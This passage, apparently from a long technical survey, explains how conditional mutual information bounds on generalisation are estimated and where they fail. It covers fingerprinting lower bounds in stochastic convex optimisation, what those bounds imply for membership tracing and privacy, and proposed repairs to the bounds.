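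Even an uncorrected estimate can be too low. If a loss reveals the bit completely, the true information is ln 2, but the estimate is the entropy of the bits that were drawn. With 30 random bits, this averages about 0.017 nats below ln 2. Using each candidate for training in exactly half of the runs avoids this error.

The 2021 experiment used one supersample for CIFAR-10, so it couldn't measure how the result varied between supersamples. Two are hardly enough to measure that, and at n = 20,000 they are not independent. Each needs 40,000 of the dataset's 60,000 images, so they share at least 20,000.

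### Pooling the pairs

Dong and colleagues put the losses from all pairs into one table instead of making a table for each pair. With 4,000 pairs and 30 runs, the table has 120,000 entries. If the entries were independent, the excess would be about 0.000004 nats. Losses from the same run are related, so the real excess is larger, but it is still far smaller than with separate tables.

Pooling helps because it produces a larger table. Dong and colleagues defend it on the ground that the frequencies in the pooled table are right on average, but the same is true of the small tables. Information estimates from the small tables are still too high because information is not a linear function of the frequencies.

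Pooling also changes what the analyst estimates. Suppose a network is always right on 90% of candidates, and right on the other 10% only when it has trained on them. An observer who knows the candidate can learn the bit from the loss for one candidate in ten, so the average information is 0.069 nats. With pooling, the observer sees the loss without knowing the candidate, and the information falls to 0.036 nats. The Jensen–Shannon upper bound on the error then falls from 0.186 to 0.1, which is the true error.

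Both bounds are valid. The pooled one is tighter but no longer shows which examples the network has memorised. Dong and colleagues say that earlier estimators were much too high at the start of Langevin training and that theirs is accurate throughout. The improvement comes partly from the larger table and partly from the smaller quantity.

### Losses that are not just right or wrong

Cross-entropy can take any value above zero, so two runs rarely give exactly the same loss. If the analyst treats every distinct value as a separate outcome, each loss identifies its run, and therefore the selection bit. The estimate is then close to ln 2 for every network.

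Dong and colleagues avoid this with kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed loss with a small bell curve and adds up the curves. Very narrow curves return the estimate to ln 2, and very wide ones hide real differences. Dong and colleagues set the width with a standard rule of thumb.

Randomly rounding each loss to 0 or 1 removes the need to choose a bin width and leaves a two-by-two table. The analyst can skip the random draws by counting a loss of 0.2 as 0.2 of a 1 and 0.8 of a 0, which gives the same table on average with less noise. The losses must lie between 0 and 1, so the result for a truncated cross-entropy doesn't cover the part that was cut off.

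### The cost of retraining

The digit experiment needed 600 training runs for its four sample sizes. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that their experiments, on small networks and a pretrained one, took two to three days on a cluster with 16 graphics processors. A model that takes a week to train would need 30 weeks of computing for a single supersample with 30 selections. None of these five papers tests a language model.

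Pretraining saves time, but if the candidates were part of the pretraining data, the network has already been trained on the ghosts, and the estimate misses any overfitting from pretraining. This overlap is harder to rule out for models pretrained on text from the internet than for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

With thousands of examples, even a full leave-one-out calculation takes a lot of computation. Rammal and colleagues left out only ten examples and report that the calculation took one to two days on two graphics processors. They wrote in the abstract of their preprint that the bounds "can be computed easily", and in the published abstract that they are "easier to compute" than other bounds of this kind.

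### Using the ghosts as a test set

The main objection to these estimates is that anyone who holds the ghost examples can test the model on them. With 20,000 ghost examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that a trained model's true error is within one percentage point of its error on them. This test requires one training run, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiment used 40 runs at the same sample size and produced a bound of 16% on a generalisation gap of 5%.

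The test-set limit also comes with a stated confidence, whereas a supersample bound calculated from estimated information is only an estimate. A single test on few ghosts is imprecise, with a margin of about 16 percentage points for 75 ghosts. But an analyst who trains 150 networks for a supersample bound has already recorded their ghost errors in step 5 and can average them too.

The usual reply is that the bounds are meant to help explain generalisation, whereas measuring a test error does not show why it is high or low. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced CMI as a framework for studying generalisation. Rammal and colleagues hope that such theories will guide the design of networks and training methods, and Hellström and Durisi write that their family of bounds is "potentially powerful enough" to provide this guidance.

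The experiments give this reply little support for comparing training procedures. Hellström and Durisi's bounds identified the best and worst settings, but the test error used to check them came from the same runs and ranks the settings directly. The leave-one-out bounds ranked two tasks wrongly. None of the five papers uses an estimated bound to choose a change in training and then checks whether the generalisation gap shrinks. The closest case is the fairness work described earlier, where the group sizes in a bound suggested balanced training batches, but this did not require estimating any information.

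The Langevin experiments offer better support for a narrower explanation, suggesting that much of what weight-based bounds count has no effect on predictions. The 2019 upper bound on the information in the weights kept growing, while the generalisation gap and the information in the predictions stayed small. A test set can't show this difference between weights and predictions. However, the 2019 bound may overstate what the weights contain. With far more than 30 runs, separate tables for each pair could also show which examples a network memorises.

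These results show where the information is, but not why training leaves so little of it in the predictions. As with the exact bounds, explaining this requires an argument about the algorithm, such as the one behind the Langevin bounds of Haghifam and colleagues.

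## Accurate learners that must reveal which examples they were trained on

Analysing an algorithm can give a small bound only if its output reveals little information about which examples it was trained on. In *stochastic convex optimisation*, a standard setting for studying gradient methods, the output often reveals a lot. For every sufficiently accurate learner, there is some data distribution on which it reveals a large number of its training examples, even though its generalisation gap is small.

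In this setting, the model w is a point in a convex set, here the ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For each example z, the loss ℓ(w, z) is convex in w and changes by at most a constant times the distance w moves. The excess risk is the model's population risk minus the lowest population risk in the ball. Order 1/ε² examples are enough to keep the excess risk to at most ε, for any d. Stochastic gradient descent reaches this rate, and so does minimising the training loss plus a suitable penalty on the length of w.

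Other methods fail because some models with the lowest possible training loss overfit unless n grows in proportion to d. A bound that covers all models at once therefore cannot explain why the good methods work. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, argues that the setting resembles neural networks with more parameters than examples, because success depends on how the algorithm picks the model. Supersample bounds take the algorithm into account, so this setting is a fair test of them.

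### The training mean in high dimension

Let each example be a list of d random signs divided by √d, so it has length 1. Let the loss be ½‖w‖² − ⟨w, z⟩, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and ⟨w, z⟩ is the inner product. The model with the lowest training loss is then the mean of the training examples. If the signs are fair coin flips, its expected gap is 1/n and its expected excess risk is 1/(2n), whatever the dimension.

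With 1,000 training examples, the mean contains one thousandth of each of them, so its inner product with a training example is about 0.001. Its inner product with a ghost is zero on average. Both vary with a standard deviation of about 1/√(nd), which is 0.000125 for d = 64,000. An observer who picks the candidate with the smaller loss in each pair then almost never makes a mistake. In lower dimensions the guesses are worse, but the gap stays at 0.001:

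| Dimension | Pairs guessed correctly from the losses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 98.7% |
| 64,000 | Practically all |

In the earlier example with the mean of 1,000 single numbers, the loss difference of a pair carried only 0.0000005 nats when the observer did not know the supersample. In high dimension, random examples are nearly perpendicular, so the other 999 hardly obscure any one example's contribution to the mean. The loss differences then carry close to ln 2 nats per pair. The part of the loss that differs between examples, −⟨w, z⟩, ranges over an interval of length 2, so the square-root bound is about 2.35, more than 2,000 times the gap.

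### Gradient descent in exponentially many dimensions

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, built a problem on which ordinary gradient descent has a gap of order 1/√n and a CMI of order n. Each coordinate of each example is a fair bit, 0 or 1, and the loss is

Σₖ z(k)w(k)² + λ⟨w, z⟩ + max(0, largest coordinate of w),

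where λ is a small constant. For n = 20, the construction has about 629 million coordinates, and around 600 of them are 0 in all 20 training examples. On those 600 coordinates only the last term of the training loss has any effect. Over 800 steps, it moves each of them by one step of 0.005, while the other coordinates stay much closer to zero. The final weights therefore show which coordinates were 0 throughout the training set. A ghost almost certainly has a 1 in one of those places, so the observer can rule it out.

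Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not help. In so many dimensions, even tiny noise in each coordinate adds up to a large movement. To keep the loss roughly unchanged for n = 20, the standard deviation must be well below 0.00004, which is too small to hide steps of 0.005. Haghifam and colleagues prove that for large n no noise level works, even if the analyst chooses it with full knowledge of the distribution. PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same problem, with both ordinary and almost exchangeable priors. Uniform stability gives a bound of the correct order, 1/√n.

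The number of dimensions grows like n²2ⁿ here. A separate example, in which each data point has a single non-zero coordinate, needs only 2n² dimensions. In that example, even the bounds based on evaluated CMI do not shrink as n grows.

### Lower bounds for every accurate learner

Those examples concern one algorithm, so a different algorithm with the same accuracy might have revealed less. Livni ruled this out for the unconditional information I(W; S), using the squared distance ‖w − z‖² as the loss. For every learner that guarantees an excess risk of ε from n examples, there is a distribution of scaled signs on which I(W; S) is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithms. With n fixed, this lower bound grows in proportion to the dimension d, although the number of examples needed does not. The constant in the proof is below 10⁻²⁸, so the theorem shows how the information grows with d but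 not how large it is in any realistic problem.

A single example contains d signs, so a large I(W; S) could come from memorising one example, which adds at most ln 2 nats to the CMI. Livni therefore asked whether a learner could reach the optimal excess risk of order 1/√n with a CMI below order √n. Training on √n randomly chosen examples gives a CMI of at most √n ln 2, but raises the excess risk to order n^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples, the excess risk is then of order 0.1 instead of 0.01.

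*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a learner's excess risk is at most ε with high probability on every distribution, then its CMI is at least of order 1/ε² on some distribution. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as a parabola, order 1/ε examples are enough to learn, and the CMI is at least of order 1/ε. In both cases, a learner with the optimal sample size reveals a constant fraction of its selection bits, so the CMI bound on its generalisation gap does not shrink as n grows. Conditioning on one pair at a time does not lower the order of this bound. The result also implies that no compression scheme of a fixed size is an optimal learner, since a scheme that keeps k examples has CMI at most k ln(2n).

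High CMI could still consist of faint evidence about every example, too weak to identify any of them. Attias and colleagues therefore consider an adversary who sees the model, the data distribution and one example at a time, and has to say whether the example was in the training set. For every learner with the optimal sample size, there is a distribution on which the adversary identifies a constant fraction of the training set with constant probability. The chance of wrongly accusing even one of n fresh examples can be as small as the adversary likes, provided the dimension is at least of order n² log n. (The conference version required n⁴ log n.)

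*On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓ_p Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) reduced the required dimension to order n for a fixed rate of false accusations, and it requires the learner to be accurate only on average. For 1,000 examples, the required dimension drops from more than 10³⁰⁰ in the gradient-descent construction to a constant times 1,000. The results also cover other measures of the length of w, such as the p-th root of the sum of |w(k)|ᵖ. For p between 1 and 2, a learner with excess risk ε must make on the order of 1/ε² examples traceable. For p above 2, the number is of order 1/ε^p, up to a factor that depends on p.

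### How fingerprinting works

The proofs that cover every learner use *fingerprinting*, a technique from research on privacy attacks. The idea is that an accurate model must resemble the mean of the distribution, and the learner gets information about that mean only from its training examples. For example, if the loss is −⟨w, z⟩ and the examples are vectors of scaled signs with mean θ, the lowest possible population risk is −‖θ‖.

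1. *Draw the mean at random.* In each coordinate, let the average p of the signs have a density proportional to (1 − p²)^(κ/2−1). A larger κ puts θ closer to zero, and the average of ‖θ‖² is 1/(κ + 1).
2. *Use the learner's accuracy.* An excess risk of at most ε means that ⟨W, θ⟩ is at least ‖θ‖ − ε on average. Choosing κ ≈ 1/(4ε²) makes the length of θ about 2ε, so ⟨W, θ⟩ averages at least about ε.
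3. *Relate the mean to the examples.* Look at one coordinate, with signs z₁, …, zₙ and output w, and let g(p) be the average output when the signs have mean p. Changing p affects g only through the probabilities of the possible training sets, and differentiating those probabilities gives (1 − p²)g′(p) = E[w Σᵢ(zᵢ − p)]. Averaging over p, integrating by parts and adding up the coordinates gives

   E⟨W, Σᵢ(Zᵢ − θ)⟩ = κ E⟨W, θ⟩.

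The right side is at least about 1/(4ε). If ε is 0.01, the n inner products ⟨W, Zᵢ − θ⟩ add up to at least 25. For d ≥ 32n, their squares add up to at most about 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least 25²/2 ≈ 312 examples must then contribute to the sum of the inner products, and in general the number is of order 1/ε². A ghost is independent of the model, so its inner product, measured in the same way, averages zero and has a standard deviation of at most 1/√d. If d is a large enough multiple of n, a threshold separates most of the contributing training examples from nearly all ghosts.

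Since the average over θ is large, at least one θ gives a large value, and which one depends on the learner. The proof requires the learner to be accurate for every θ, because a learner that always returned the best model for one particular θ would be perfectly accurate on that distribution and reveal nothing about its training examples.

### Information in the losses

Losses carry at most as much information as the weights, so a lower bound for the weights does not give one for the losses. Yueksel closed this gap in October 2026. For the loss −⟨w, z⟩, the ghost loss minus the training loss is ⟨W, Zᵢ⟩ − ⟨W, Z′ᵢ⟩, where Z′ᵢ is the ghost. The sum in step 3 is therefore the expected sum of the signed loss differences, which is n times the expected gap. A further inequality converts it into information. For any quantity Y and a fair bit U with sign σ = ±1,

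I(Y; U) ≥ (E[σY])² / (2E[Y²]) nats.

In Yueksel's problems, the signed loss differences add up to order nε and their squares to order nε², averaged over the random means. The information is therefore at least of order (nε)²/(nε²) = n. If someone adds independent noise of standard deviation t to each loss difference, the signed sum stays the same on average and the squares grow by nt². The lower bound becomes

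n / (1 + (t/ε)²),

up to a constant. For Gaussian noise, Yueksel proves an upper bound of the same order. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.0005, as for the training mean, noise of 0.0005 leaves information of order n bits, and noise of 0.005 reduces it to about 1% of that.

The theorem covers linear predictors with a smooth convex loss, including logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of w. It assumes that:

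- the learner always returns a model in the ball and is accurate on average for every distribution in the family;
- n is of the optimal order for ε, and d is at least a constant times n;
- the loss has a non-zero slope where the prediction is zero. Otherwise the model w = 0 is already optimal, and a learner can return it without looking at the data.

The theorem's constants are weak, and for the training mean it guarantees only about 0.0004 bits per pair. Without noise, Yueksel measured between 0.89 and 0.92 bits per pair for this learner and for penalised logistic regression, with n from 50 to 3,000 and d = 64n. For the training mean, the bounds scaled by the range of the losses were at least 2.09 throughout, or 128 to 6,290 times the gap. Yueksel also checked the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

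With noise, the information in the weights no longer determines the information in the losses. One example compares the training mean with a rescaled copy, which is the mean divided by the ⅔ power of its length. Either model determines the other, so their weights carry the same information. Each is an optimal learner for its own loss, which has a quadratic penalty for the mean and a quartic penalty for the copy. With 1,000 examples, at least 32,000 dimensions and noise of 0.01, the mean's loss differences carry at most 30 bits on any distribution in the family, while the copy's carry at least 125 bits when the signs are fair coin flips.

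### Consequences for privacy and membership tests

Differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell whether a given example was in the training set, so these results restrict how private an accurate learner can be. In Yueksel's problems, an accurate learner can have a privacy parameter close to zero only if its allowed probability of violations is at least of order ε. This agrees with the CMI bound for private algorithms, which would otherwise force the learner's CMI well below order n.

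Voitovych and colleagues show that once a learner's excess risk is noticeably lower than the best private learner can guarantee, many of its training examples must be traceable, meaning that an outsider can identify them. With Euclidean lengths, 10,000 examples and 640,000 dimensions, the best private learner guarantees an excess risk of about 0.08, and the lowest that any learner can guarantee is of order 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that accepts a risk of 0.08 can protect every example, while one that reaches the optimal risk must leave a constant fraction of the training set traceable.

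In classification, by contrast, most training examples may be safe from tracing even when no private learner exists. Some classes of finite VC dimension, including thresholds, have no private learner. Voitovych and colleagues prove that any class of VC dimension D has a learner from which at most order D log² n of the n training examples can be traced.

Membership tests on real networks usually measure whether a particular training method leaks. In the setting of these theorems, no training method can prevent the leak without losing accuracy. The tests in the proofs are simple comparisons of an inner product with a threshold, and Yueksel's version needs only the losses. But the tracer knows the mean of the distribution, and the distribution is chosen to be difficult for the learner, so the theorems do not predict how many examples a test would recover from a particular network.

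With more data, a learner can also reveal a smaller fraction of its examples. The number of traceable examples depends on ε, so a learner with a million examples and a target of ε = 0.01 can train on a random subset of order 10,000 and ignore the rest, which prevents anyone from tracing more than about 1% of the data.

### Repairs to the bounds

The gap is small in all these problems, so researchers have looked for bounds that are small too. In a second 2023 paper, Wang and Mao scale the information by a stability parameter, which measures how much the loss changes when a training example changes, instead of by the range of the loss. According to *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025), the resulting bound no longer fails on the gradient-descent counterexample. The improvement as n grows comes from stability,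 because Wang and Mao show that in such an example the sign of a loss difference still reveals its bit with constant probability. Stability can also bound the gap without any information term. When the model is the mean of 1,000 examples, replacing one example moves it by at most 0.002, and the replace-one identity limits the gap to 0.002.

Sefidgaran and colleagues measure the information after simplifying the model. They multiply the weights by a random matrix that maps them to a few dimensions, add noise or round the result, and map it back. Their bound uses the CMI of the simplified model and adds a penalty for the difference between its generalisation gap and the original model's. For the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, one dimension is enough, and the bound is 8/√n for a ball of radius 1. An earlier compression method by Sefidgaran and Zaidi gives a bound of order 1/n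 for the gradient-descent counterexample.

The information term does contribute to this proof, because it bounds the gap of the simplified model. However, the resulting bound is the same for every learner in the ball, accurate or not, and a one-line argument gives a tighter bound. For the loss −⟨w, z⟩, the gap is the inner product of W with the difference between the training mean and θ. Since W has length at most 1 and that difference has average length at most 1/√n, the expected gap is at most 1/√n. For 1,000 examples, the projection bound is 0.25 and the direct bound is 0.032.

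A penalty of this kind can be the original gap in another form, as with the flatness bound of Peng and colleagues. Sefidgaran and colleagues avoid this by bounding the penalty separately, which is easy in the linear problem because the simplified model equals the original when averaged over the random matrices and the noise.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation, since the simplified model has almost the same generalisation gap as the original and no adversary can trace its training data. But a small gap is easy to achieve without memorising, for instance by ignoring the data. It is harder to achieve low risk inside the ball, and the simplified model lies far outside it. In the dimensions used in the conference version of Attias and colleagues' paper, the model's average squared length grows at least as fast as n³, where n is the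 number of training examples, so with 1,000 examples its typical length is of order 30,000. Sefidgaran and colleagues extend their result to the population risk, but for a loss that remains linear outside the ball. Attias and colleagues also prove their theorem for learners that may leave the ball, using a loss that penalises the distance, and under that loss the simplified model would have a very large risk.

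Rounding a loss to 0 or 1, as Dong and colleagues do, works for all of these problems once the losses are rescaled to between 0 and 1. For the mean of 1,000 examples in 64,000 dimensions, a single rounded loss −⟨w, z⟩ carries about 0.0000001 nats of information, compared with almost 0.7 nats for the loss difference. The resulting bound is exact but, as explained earlier, it is only another way of writing the gap.

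The last repair replaces the largest possible loss difference with a typical one. With Δᵢ for the loss difference of pair i, the bound becomes

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2 E[Δᵢ²] I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ)).

In Yueksel's problems, the losses range over an interval of constant length, but the loss differences are typically of order ε. The new bound therefore has the right order, averaged over the random means. For the mean of 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.0012 and the gap is 0.001. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the gap by the root-mean-square loss difference, 0.00102, with no information term. The new bound is smaller than this only when each pair carries less than half a nat of information, and here each carries almost 0.7. Across Yueksel's whole class, each pair carries at least a constant amount of information on average over the random means, so including the information term cannot improve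 the order of the bound.
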